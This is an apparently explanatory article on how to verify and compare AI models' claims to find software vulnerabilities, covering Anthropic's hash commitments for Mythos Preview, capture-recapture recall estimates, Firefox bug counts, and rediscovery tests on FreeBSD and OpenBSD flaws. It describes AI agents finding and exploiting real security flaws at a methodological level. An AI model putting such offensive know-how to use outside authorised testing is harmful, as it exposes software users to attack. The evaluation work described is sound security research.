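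Counting CVE entries doesn't solve this problem. At least four findings on the dashboard have two CVE numbers each, and many have none, because the maintainer decides whether to publish an advisory. Someone has to review the findings and decide which ones share a cause.

### Did the model find it?

To show that a model found a flaw, a company would need to provide the full transcript of the run, every prompt and message from a person, the exact model version, and a list of the files the model could read. An outside auditor could examine these without publishing details that would help attackers.

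Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview worked without human help after the first prompt for almost all of the flaws it found, but people contributed more to some of the attacks. For several browsers, the model found the flaws and built a basic exploit alone. Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the exploit more severe, so the finished attacks were partly human work.

People could dispute which model had found the FreeBSD flaw because official credits give little detail. The dashboard combines findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so its totals can't be used as a score for any one model.

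Another researcher with access to the model could repeat the search, but a failure wouldn't prove much. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and says a single run found the flaw from 1998. If such a search finds the flaw once on average, a complete repeat would miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

### Proving possession without revealing the flaw

Most of these checks can't be done until the details are public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The company instead published hash commitments for some of them and promised to replace each with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

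A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and the same document always gives the same code. Suppose the researcher who found the picture library's flaw in January 2024 wants to prove later that she knew about it then. As a toy hash, she takes the name of the faulty function, "width", replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet and adds the numbers: 23 + 9 + 4 + 20 + 8 = 64. She publishes 64 in January and reveals the word in March, when anyone can repeat the sum. If she claimed in March that the word had been "height", the sum would be 57 and people would know she had changed it.

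This toy example is far too weak for real use. "Render" also adds up to 64, so she could switch to that word without anyone noticing. An attacker could try every function name in the library and keep those that give 64.

Real hash functions are designed to prevent both. Anthropic used SHA-3-224, which produces 56-character codes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code, and a full bug report is too long to guess word for word.

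If Anthropic publishes a document that matches one of its codes, readers can be confident that it had exactly that document when the code appeared. But the match doesn't prove that the document is correct, that the flaw was new, or that a model wrote it. Until the document is published, readers can't even tell whether it is a real report. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty. None of their codes matches the well-known code for an empty file, but the code for a file containing one meaningless sentence would look just as convincing as the code for a real report.

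A dishonest company could also commit to a thousand guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's ledger, which contained 7,349 commitments on 2 November, offers some protection because the company says it never removes a code, even for a finding it withdraws.

The dates on the ledger are less reliable. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that a commitment's date can be earlier than the day it calculated the code. For example, the ledger dates the commitment for the FreeBSD flaw to 20 March 2026, but the document behind it contains a creation time of 14 May. The code therefore can't have existed in March, although FreeBSD's advisory independently confirms that Anthropic knew of the flaw by then.

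The date Anthropic disclosed the finding is also in doubt. The record gives 2 June, but VulnCheck noticed about a week later that the flaw was still missing from the ledger. VulnCheck also counted ten findings still undisclosed after 90 days, though they may still have been within the 135-day limit Anthropic set itself in April.

Copies made by other people can give stronger evidence of a date. Coopersmith (2026) posted *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* to a public mailing list the day after Anthropic announced the dashboard, and quoted its total of 1,596 reported flaws. The message is independent evidence that the dashboard showed that total in May. If someone outside Anthropic regularly saved public copies of the whole ledger, readers wouldn't have to rely on Anthropic for the date of each code.

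### The commitments from April 2026

The April announcement included codes for fifteen documents, covering about a dozen flaws and exploits affecting browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and a program that runs virtual machines. In July, Anthropic had not yet released any of the documents. This didn't necessarily break its promise, because even for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline would have been 20 August. It is unclear how many it had released by December.

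Some of the flaws may already be public. The November dashboard lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and one that gives ordinary FreeBSD users full control. Both resemble flaws that Anthropic described in April.

But resemblance is weaker evidence than a matching code. One of the April documents concerns a cryptography flaw that lets an attacker bypass certificate checks, and the dashboard lists flaws in two libraries, Botan and wolfSSL, that could fit. The dashboard's codes can't be compared with the April ones, because Anthropic used a different hash function and a different document format. Anthropic would have to publish the original April document to show which flaw it meant. The dashboard contains no possible matches for the phone and one of the operating systems, because they are closed-source and it covers only open-source software.

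## How many flaws did the model miss?

All these checks apply to flaws a model has reported. They can't reveal the ones it overlooked, and an attacker may need only one of those.

Testers usually measure what a search misses by its recall, the share of the flaws present that it finds. Recall is easy to calculate on a benchmark of known flaws. If an agent exploits 30 of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, its recall on that list is 75 per cent, and the testers can see which ten it missed. But the software may also contain flaws that aren't on the list.

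When a model searches for unknown flaws, there is no complete list to check its findings against. Suppose it finds 40 real flaws in the invented picture library. Its recall, the share of all the flaws that it found, is 100 per cent if the library had 40 flaws and 4 per cent if it had 1,000, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

An agent's report that it found no bug is harder to check than a bug report, because a reviewer would have to show that the code has no flaws, which is rarely practical. Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model caused crashes at about 600. Nobody can grade the other 6,400 results, because some of that code must be sound and some must contain flaws that the model missed, and nobody knows which is which.

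Hindsight can reveal some misses. Once Anthropic knew about the 1998 flaw in OpenBSD, it could have counted as a miss any run that examined the same file and found nothing. Logs can help too, as in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an account of a large AI search of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's staff saw the models try repeatedly to break out of the browser's protections by tampering with the templates that JavaScript objects share. The attempts failed because Mozilla had already locked those templates. This is decent evidence that the defence works, but not that the surrounding code is free of flaws.

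### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists software faults among the things people have counted with it.

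Suppose one search of the picture library finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. The first search therefore found 12 of the second search's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first search's recall is also 40 per cent, and its 40 flaws are 40 per cent of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the searches found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 remain unseen.

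This estimate is rough even in ideal conditions, because it is based on only 12 matches. A standard formula for the error gives a range of about 65 to 130. The estimate also depends on recognising when two reports describe the same flaw. If the reviewers spotted only 6 of the 12 matches, they would estimate a total of 200.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the library has 100 flaws, but the same model carries out both searches and can't recognise 50 of them. If the first search finds 40 of the other 50 and the second finds 30, they should share about 24, since 40 × 30 / 50 = 24. Putting 24 into the formula gives a total of 50, which is the number of flaws the model can recognise, not the number in the library. The first search's recall therefore appears to be 80 per cent, and the two searches together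 seem to have missed only 4 flaws, when they actually missed 54.

Using two different models only partly solves this, because some flaws are easier for any model to find. Suppose each model has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of 50 easy flaws and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the other 50. On average, each model finds 40 flaws, and 25 of those are the same for both. The estimate is then 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, far below the true total of 100, even though one model finding a flaw doesn't change the other's chance of finding it.

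The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic gives each agent a different file, which is a sensible way to find more flaws but removes the repeat finds that capture-recapture needs. If two searches covered mostly different files and both found only 3 of the same flaws, the formula would give a total of 400.

Two searches don't provide enough data to show whether the estimate is too high or too low. They provide three numbers, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists as the data the method requires: how many flaws were found only by the first search, only by the second, and by both. The simple formula uses all three to estimate the total and each search's chance of finding a flaw, which leaves no data to check the estimate. With more searches, statisticians can try to measure how strongly the results are linked, but the data still can't show the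 existence of a flaw that every search is bound to miss.

### How well this works on software

Software engineers used capture-recapture long before language models existed, often to decide whether inspectors could stop checking a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) explains that if most defects were each found by only one inspector, many more probably remain. It reports that the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results. It also cites evidence that capture-recapture was more accurate than a method that fits statistical distributions to inspection data.

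Later researchers applied this method to crowdtesting, in which a company asks many outsiders to test its program. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) used a version that allows for some bugs being easier to find than others and some batches of reports containing more bugs. In its example, six batches contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the method predicted a total of 24. The paper also cites a systematic review of such estimators in software engineering. The review found three most effective, two of which allow for differences between bugs and one for differences between searchers. Another paper, *Crowdtesting* (2018), cites a version for correlated searches.

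These results don't transfer easily to AI. Four runs of the same model share most of their weaknesses, so they provide less independent evidence than four human inspectors with different training and habits. The estimates also cover defects in general, and severe security flaws may be harder to find than most defects.

The total number of flaws may not be the most useful measure. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) argues against counting faults because users care about how likely they are to run into one. It argues for coverage methods instead, which came into software through fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes.

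A simple coverage method estimates the chance that another run will find a new flaw. If 20 flaws each turn up exactly once in 1,000 similar runs, that chance is about 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The estimate would help someone decide whether to pay for more runs. It can't rule out flaws that a different model would find, or that an attacker might find by using the software in ways an ordinary user doesn't.

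### Runs, cost and luck

How much a search finds also depends on how long it continues. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The fairer figure is the nearly $20,000 cost of the whole search, which also produced several dozen other findings. Their search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

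Suppose each run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. A thousand runs will all miss it about 37 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The table shows how the odds improve with more runs, at $20 a run.

| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $20 |
| 100 | 10% | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $20,000 |
| 2,300 | 90% | $46,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | $60,000 |

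So the same model could look incapable of finding the flaw on a budget of $2,000 and quite reliable on one of $60,000.

But Anthropic's runs weren't identical, because each agent had its own file. Perhaps only five runs examined the right file, and each had a 20 per cent chance of success. The search would then find the flaw 67 per cent of the time, much as before. Ten more runs on that file would raise this to 96 per cent for about $200. If every run had a 1-in-1,000 chance instead, reaching 96 per cent would cost more than $40,000 extra.

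A report on such a search should therefore give the total number of runs and their cost, the programs and files examined, the number of runs on each, and the failures. If a company searches 50 programs and describes only its three best finds, readers can't tell what to expect from the next program. Carlini and colleagues give the runs and costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but they picked those examples for being particularly interesting. Their test on 7,000 entry points is a better guide to typical results because they say how many places they tried.

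### Why Firefox's numbers went up

Firefox's bug counts seem to show simple progress. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reported that Anthropic had found 22 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148 in February 2026. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Jacobs's news report on the announcement, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, uses the two numbers to contrast the models.

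The number of flaws rated high rose from 14 to 180, so a looser definition of a vulnerability doesn't explain the increase. The search method also changed along with the model. Anthropic ran the first search, starting with the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla then built its own scaffold, refined the instructions and ran many agents in parallel on files that people and automated tools had selected. It found more flaws with Opus 4.6 this way, apparently in addition to the 22. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques, but its posts don't give the number of runs or the cost, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

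Counts from successive searches are hard to compare even if the effort stays the same, because each search leaves fewer flaws to find, and those left are usually harder to find. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the first search finds 40 on average, leaving 15 easy ones and 45 hard ones. If the maintainers fix those 40 and run the same model again, it finds only about 15.

Suppose a better model finds 90 per cent of easy flaws and 20 per cent of hard ones. It would have found 55 in the original program, but it finds about 23 in the repaired one. Comparing that with the older model's 40 would make the better model look worse.

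Counts can also rise when programmers add new code, more people start looking, or a new technique finds flaws that older ones couldn't. Mozilla compared the AI searches to the early days of fuzzing and expected a large backlog of flaws that people could now find. The bugs it later fixed included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. The 271 flaws probably include much of this backlog, which searches of the same code can clear only once.

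Mozilla's later figures don't reveal whether the backlog is shrinking, because each one counts something different.

| Version | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 148, February 2026 | 22 | CVE entries from Anthropic's search, leaving out 90 less serious bugs |
| 150, April 2026 | 271 | Individual bugs found with Mythos Preview |
| 153, July 2026 | 63 | CVE entries from all sources, three of which group an unstated number of bugs |
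| 159, October 2026 | 167 | CVE entries from all sources, with internally found memory bugs listed separately |

Mozilla used to group the memory bugs its own staff found under a few CVE entries. In Firefox 150, three such entries covered 316 bugs, including some that Mozilla had found by other means. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each of these bugs now gets its own advisory, and that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September. They warn that CVE counts alone aren't a reliable measure of security.

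Outsiders' reports are easier to compare, because Mozilla listed most of them individually even before the change. The advisory for version 153 (Mozilla, 2026) lists about 60, including three from an OpenAI researcher. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, outsiders reported 65 of the flaws fixed in version 159, and 41 of those came from OpenAI. Version 159 came out only two weeks after version 158, while releases before September were usually about four weeks apart. Outside reports therefore arrived faster in October, but mostly because OpenAI had begun to send many more.

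### Did Mozilla find them all?

In its April announcement, Mozilla wrote that software defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all". Jacobs reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, told Wired that the new tools cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". Mozilla's evidence was that it had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't. But a model can find some flaws of every kind and still miss most of the flaws. Two weeks later, Mozilla said more cautiously that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs.

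Any flaw that was in Firefox in April but was found later is one the April search missed, so later discoveries can set an upper limit on recall. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports one batch of later discoveries, which may include some of the 41 flaws that OpenAI reported for version 159. But programmers may have introduced some of the flaws in this batch after April.

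Old versions of Firefox help with this problem. Mozilla released version 115 in July 2023 and still fixes it, but no longer adds features. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports that an October 2026 update to version 115 fixed 80 vulnerabilities. Nearly all of them must have existed since at least 2023. If they were also in the current version, as is usual, they were there during the April search.

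Mozilla fixed about 308 flaws found with Mythos Preview in April, counting those in releases other than version 150. If the search missed all 80 of the old flaws, it found at most 308 of 388, or 79 per cent. The true figure is probably much lower, since this leaves out flaws fixed in every other release since April and flaws that nobody has found yet. However, Mozilla may have already found a few of the 80 in the spring but taken months to fix them. The search also concentrated on selected files, so some of the flaws it missed may be in code that the model never read.

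Mozilla may already have the data for a more direct estimate. Outsiders reported 41 of the security bugs it fixed in April, and its staff check the model's findings against known issues. If the model had independently found 10 of those 41, its estimated recall would be about a quarter. That estimate would be too high if the outsiders had used similar models or mostly reported easy flaws.

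## Can two models be compared on the same flaw?

Mozilla's counts can't show which model is better at finding flaws, because other things changed along with the model. A fairer comparison would give two models the same flawed code and count how often each one finds the flaw. An unpublished zero-day would be ideal, since neither model can have read about it. But outsiders usually learn of a zero-day only when somebody publishes it, which makes it an n-day.

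### What publication does to a test

Once a flaw is published, it may enter models' training data. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a test of language skills, points out that evaluators can sometimes detect such contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

A published flaw is still a fair test for a model that finished training before publication, provided that the model can't look it up and the prompt doesn't reveal it, so the same test can be fair to one model but not to another. In one set of test cases from *JavaVulBench* (2026), a collection of Java flaws, none predated the oldest models' training cutoffs, but up to 59 per cent predated those of the newest models. The four strongest models did better on the flaws published after their cutoffs, perhaps because the older flaws were harder. Publication before a model's cutoff therefore shows only that memory could have helped.

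The training data for a model trained in the summer of 2026, for example, could have included FreeBSD's March advisory on CVE-2026-4747, Anthropic's explanation of the flaw, and later articles about it. Some of those articles came from people who had tested other models on the flaw and published the transcripts, which contained the correct answers.

Once a flaw is published, the evaluator also knows where to look. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, write that a patch "provides a roadmap to the bug". An evaluator who has read the patch knows the file, the function and the kind of mistake, and has to decide how much of this to tell the model. Leaving out the CVE number doesn't help much if the prompt contains only the faulty function, because finding that function among millions of lines of code was a large part of the original work.

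### What the April tests gave the models

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, three security companies tested other models on published flaws that Mythos had found. Those models were available within weeks of the FreeBSD advisory, so they had probably not been trained on it, but all of them could have been trained on MIT's 2007 advisory about the matching flaw in Kerberos.

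Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, describes giving models the faulty code by itself in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports tests on whole files and then on single functions. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes an agent workflow that splits each file into parts.

| Test | What the model received | Runs | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
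|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty function and an explanation of its context, plus a hint about numbers that wrap around for OpenBSD | One call to each of 8 models | All 8 models found it | One model explained it fully, another partly |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file and a request to find the vulnerability | 8 for each of 5 models | 2 of 40 runs put the right function first, with a partial explanation | 1 of 40 runs, likewise |
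| Semgrep, single function | The faulty function and the same kind of request | 8 for each of 5 models | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of it in all 16 runs | The same two models explained most of it in 14 of 16 runs |
| Vidoc | One part of the file for each agent, with access to the other files | 3 for each of 2 models | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3. GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3. GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |

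Vidoc also tried three other targets. Both models found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in every run, but had only partial success on FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

All three companies sell tools that look for vulnerabilities. AISLE and Vidoc conclude that the system around the model matters more than access to a particular model, and they sell such systems. Semgrep recommends letting conventional software pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, which is close to its own business. Semgrep (2026) also announced that it had received a grant from OpenAI and has early access to several AI companies' models. These interests don't make the results wrong, and all three published at least some of their prompts or outputs.

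Semgrep's headline claim, that none of the five models found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", is harsher than its data. It is fair for the tests on whole files. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did quite well when given single functions, so the claim is true only if supplying the function counts as such a hint. Some of the single-function scores are too generous, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro got partial credit on FreeBSD eight times for naming the right function, when that was the only function it had.

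### Why Opus 4.6 failed one test and passed another

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. These results are compatible because the model had a different task in each test.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports that the OpenBSD file has 4,461 lines, 179 of them in the faulty routine. A model that reads the whole file sees many suspicious places and has to choose one to report first. In Vidoc's workflow, the model first planned how to divide the file, and then a separate agent examined each part. The FreeBSD file had 42 parts, with the faulty function in part 30. Because one agent examined only that part, the function didn't have to look more suspicious than the rest of the file. The workflow could also return up to 42 main findings, whereas Semgrep gave full credit only for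 the first finding in each run. Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms the other agents raised.

Semgrep's single-function test supports this explanation. When Opus 4.6 saw only the OpenBSD function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three parts in all eight runs. It usually missed one, apparently the wrap-around of the numbers, which AISLE's prompt had mentioned. Vidoc accepted any answer with an equivalent root cause, so it might have counted some of these incomplete answers as exact.

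On FreeBSD, much of the difference comes from the grading. Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs, but it named a different problem first each time, so Semgrep didn't count these runs as successes. The problem it named first may also have been real, since AISLE later reported two other bugs in the same part of FreeBSD, and the maintainer confirmed at least one of them.

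The results for GPT-5.4 are harder to explain. The model described most of the OpenBSD flaw in six of eight runs when it had only the function, but never found the flaw in Vidoc's workflow. It may have divided the file badly, or Vidoc may have graded more strictly. It may also have been unlucky, since a model that succeeds half the time fails three times in a row one time in eight. Even three out of three against none out of three isn't statistically significant (p = 0.10 on Fisher's exact test). Four out of four against none out of four would be (p = 0.03).

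More runs on one flaw still wouldn't show which model is better in general, because the ranking can change with the flaw. In Semgrep's whole-file runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function eight times out of eight and Opus 4.6 never did. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function seven times and Qwen once.

### The same function after the fix

A reader named Chase Brower gave one of AISLE's models the corrected FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the faulty and corrected versions through six models, three times each. All 18 runs on the faulty version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version also reported a flaw. The usual argument was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. That is wrong, because FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

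Three of the models called both versions vulnerable every time. They calculated sensible figures for the overflow in the faulty version, so they weren't just guessing, but nobody could have used their verdicts to tell which version was safe. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a fairly small model that anyone can download, was right in all six runs. Fort acknowledges that his prompts probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

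Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a detector flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. The detector gets a perfect score when tested on one flawed function. On the whole program, it produces 6,670 reports, of which 10 are correct. That is one in 667, barely better than the one in 1,000 expected from picking functions at random. Checking every report at ten minutes each would take about 1,100 hours.

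The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is probably lower than two-thirds, since a function that differs from a vulnerable one by a single check is unusually hard to judge. But false alarms are common on real software too. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which covered 24 open-source projects and modules, found that many specialised detectors had high rates of false reports. General-purpose agents gave fewer warnings, but some of those were also wrong.

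Earlier researchers had used corrected code as a control on a larger scale. *TREAT* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro called both the flawed and the corrected version vulnerable in 72.4 per cent of pairs, while Qwen2.5 72B called both safe in 81.3 per cent. A test with only flawed code would have made Gemini look far better than Qwen, although neither could usually tell the two versions apart. GPT-4.1 reportedly judged 90.8 per cent of the pairs correctly, which is hard to reconcile with *Trusting the Tool* (2026). That paper summarises earlier work on the same collection, PrimeVul, as showing that models rarely get both versions right.

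A model can also reach a correct verdict through incorrect reasoning. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten models the flawed and corrected code for 114 CVEs, and 30.3 per cent of the correct verdicts came with incorrect reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty line as good practice, so a developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place.

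In the same experiment, the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasoning fell from 34.6 to 26.1 per cent when Lu and colleagues told the models which type of flaw to look for. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may reason better, but graders still need to read the explanations.

### Searching without a given location

AISLE answered the objection about isolated code with a second experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that examines every file in a project separately. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, a second call looks for vulnerabilities, and several rounds of review then test whether each finding can be rejected.

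Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel using GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores further, with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, including a memory flaw about 26 years old, but he doesn't say how many were false.

This shows that a cheap model can find new bugs in a large system without being told where they are. It is weaker evidence about CVE-2026-4747, because the results for that flaw come from separate runs on the file that contains it. Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. Fort argues that the location makes no difference, since the scanner treats every file alike. That is a good argument about detection, but in a full search the flaw would have been one of hundreds of findings and might not have ranked in the top 40.

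The extra review reduced the false alarms. On the corrected file, only one of 18 runs reported the old flaw. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong in all three runs on the isolated corrected function, was right in all three. But its detection rate on the faulty version fell from three out of three to two out of three. Fort counted only findings related to CVE-2026-4747, so a run could raise other false alarms and still pass.

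In August 2026, APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an article by Niels Provos, who had committed the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998. He used IronCurtain, his open-source framework for running agents, to test whether publicly available models could find his mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, but couldn't prove it because the container couldn't run OpenBSD. Provos then used Opus 4.6 with what he calls "some manual steering". Opus wrote a program that tried huge numbers of inputs and isolated the values that trigger the flaw. The model then crashed a real OpenBSD system.

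Provos knew the flaw very well and had pointed the agents at the old code. He doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the experiment shows that these models can find and demonstrate the flaw with help, but not how often they would do so alone. He later used an improved version of the workflow to look for unknown flaws, and reports new findings in four widely used projects. A model from a different company, Z.AI's GLM 5.1, found one that had been present for 18 years. Those searches are better evidence that models can find unknown flaws, although most of the details were still secret when the article appeared.

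### What a fair comparison would require

None of these rediscovery tests included Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether it is better than the other models. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD to find that flaw, while the April testers made between one and eight runs per model in each set-up. The April testers had a much smaller budget, but their models also had far less code to search. Nobody knows how often Mythos Preview would succeed under those conditions.

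A test built from one model's discoveries also favours that model. Suppose two models each find 50 of the 100 flaws in a program, with 25 in common. On a test made from the first model's discoveries, the first model has already found every flaw and the second finds half. A test made from the second model's discoveries would reverse the result. The April tests used Mythos Preview's most impressive finds, which puts every other model at this disadvantage.

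A fair comparison would therefore need:

- several dozen undisclosed flaws that neither model had helped to find;
- the same prompt for both models, with no hint about the location or the kind of mistake;
- the same scaffold, and a budget in money or computing time that the evaluators set in advance;
- a corrected version of each program, mixed in with the faulty ones, so that the models don't know which is which;
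- graders who check every report and don't know which model wrote it.

A shared scaffold may favour the model it suits better. Evaluators could add a second round in which each developer supplies its own scaffold, but that round would compare complete systems rather than models.

The results should also list which flaws each model found, because the same totals can be strong or weak evidence that one model is better. Suppose one model finds 20 of 40 flaws and the other finds 12. If the 12 are all among the 20, the models differ on eight flaws, all found by the first model. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If they have only six flaws in common, they differ on 20, of which the first model found 14, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

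### Tests that meet some of these conditions

David and Gervais, at University College London, tested three models on the same six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with the same instructions, tools and limits. Each model had three attempts per flaw and received the file but no description of the flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2 in none. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, and no model found the OpenBSD one.

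The Claude result is probably for the original Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, not Opus 4.7, because the identifier in the paper is claude-opus-4-20250514. If so, the gap between it and GPT-5.5 partly reflects almost a year of progress. Three attempts are also too few for hard flaws, since a model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would fail all three about half the time.

The three models submitted 53 reports. Six matched the intended flaw and one described a different Mythos-linked flaw in the same file, but David and Gervais don't say how many of the other 46 described real flaws. They call for future tests to include "matched negatives", meaning similar code without the flaw.

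Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), published in August, used many more flaws and included Mythos. The test covered four codebases with 144 confirmed flaws of one kind, which let a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found 20 (13.9 per cent), and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 per cent. But Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw. Semgrep also graded Mythos's results with a language model, but used fixed matching rules for the other models. The effect of the scaffold could easily be larger than the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst. Semgrep doesn't say whether the flaws were undisclosed.

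Another approach is to keep replacing the flaws. mufeedvh announced *N-Day-Bench*, a test that takes new flaws from public advisories every month and gives each model 24 steps to explore the code as it was just before the fix. This works as long as the first public trace of each flaw comes after the cutoff of every model compared. ZeroPath, another company that sells security tools, uses the latest versions of important internet software with no known vulnerabilities. Nobody can have published the answers, but the number of flaws to find is also unknown. Its test also includes versions from 2010 and 2015, where memory could help a great deal.

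Some private tests, such as OpenAI's Sandbox Bench and Irregular's FrontierCyber, have included undisclosed flaws in comparisons of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't examine those flaws or check that the two models had the same budget. AISLE ran a small test of this kind on its 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw before publishing the details. Six models examined the file containing the flaw and found it in 17 of 19 runs. Scores that high could hardly separate the models. The test was also bound to suit AISLE's own scanner, which had originally found the flaw.

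An evaluator who keeps serious flaws secret for the sake of a test leaves users exposed. The evaluator can instead report each flaw to the maintainer and run every model during the usual 90 days before publication, while the maintainer prepares a fix. Each flaw can then be used for only a few months, but the evaluator can also run older models on new flaws, as long as their developers still offer those models. Each developer would also need to promise not to train on the test's prompts and answers, since a later model could otherwise learn about the flaws from an earlier model's reports.

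## How do controlled tests differ from searches of real software?

In a controlled test, the evaluator knows that each flaw is there, even if it is unpublished, whereas someone searching the current version of a program doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Evaluators mostly use five designs, which the invented picture library can illustrate:

- **Puzzle challenge:** an author writes a small picture viewer without a width check and hides a secret text behind it.
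- **Planted flaw:** an evaluator deletes a working check from the real library.
- **Reproduction of a known flaw:** the agent gets the library as it was in January 2024, before the fix, and has to write a picture that crashes it.
- **Simulated network:** the evaluator builds an imitation office network in which one machine runs the old library, and the agent has to get from there to the payroll records.
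- **Open search:** the agent gets today's version of the library.

| Design | Is a flaw known to exist? | Is its place given? | Is the answer public? | Who grades? | Which defences are on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle challenge | Yes | Roughly, since the program is small | Often, because players publish solutions | A program that checks the secret text | Only those that belong to the puzzle |
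| Planted flaw | Yes | Usually only the project | Not before the test | A program, using the evaluator's list | Few, because evaluators usually build the program for testing |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Yes | Anything from no hint to the exact line | Usually | A program, sometimes with a language model | Varies, and the test may cover only one component |
| Simulated network | Yes, the designers build a route | Only the starting point | Usually not | A program that counts completed steps | Often no defenders and no alarms |
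| Open search | No | No | Not if the flaw is new | Reviewers and maintainers | Those of the real product, unless the tester turns some off |

CVE-Bench is a reproduction test, even in its "zero-day" setting, because its makers took the flaws from a public catalogue.

### Puzzles and planted flaws

Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, has largely stopped being useful for comparing the best models. LLM Stats' *CyBench*, a page that collects scores, lists only Claude Mythos Preview, at 100 per cent, and Grok-4.1 Thinking, at 39 per cent, so it is thin evidence by itself. But Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic had been using. In July, Constantin (2026) described this as a general problem in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*.

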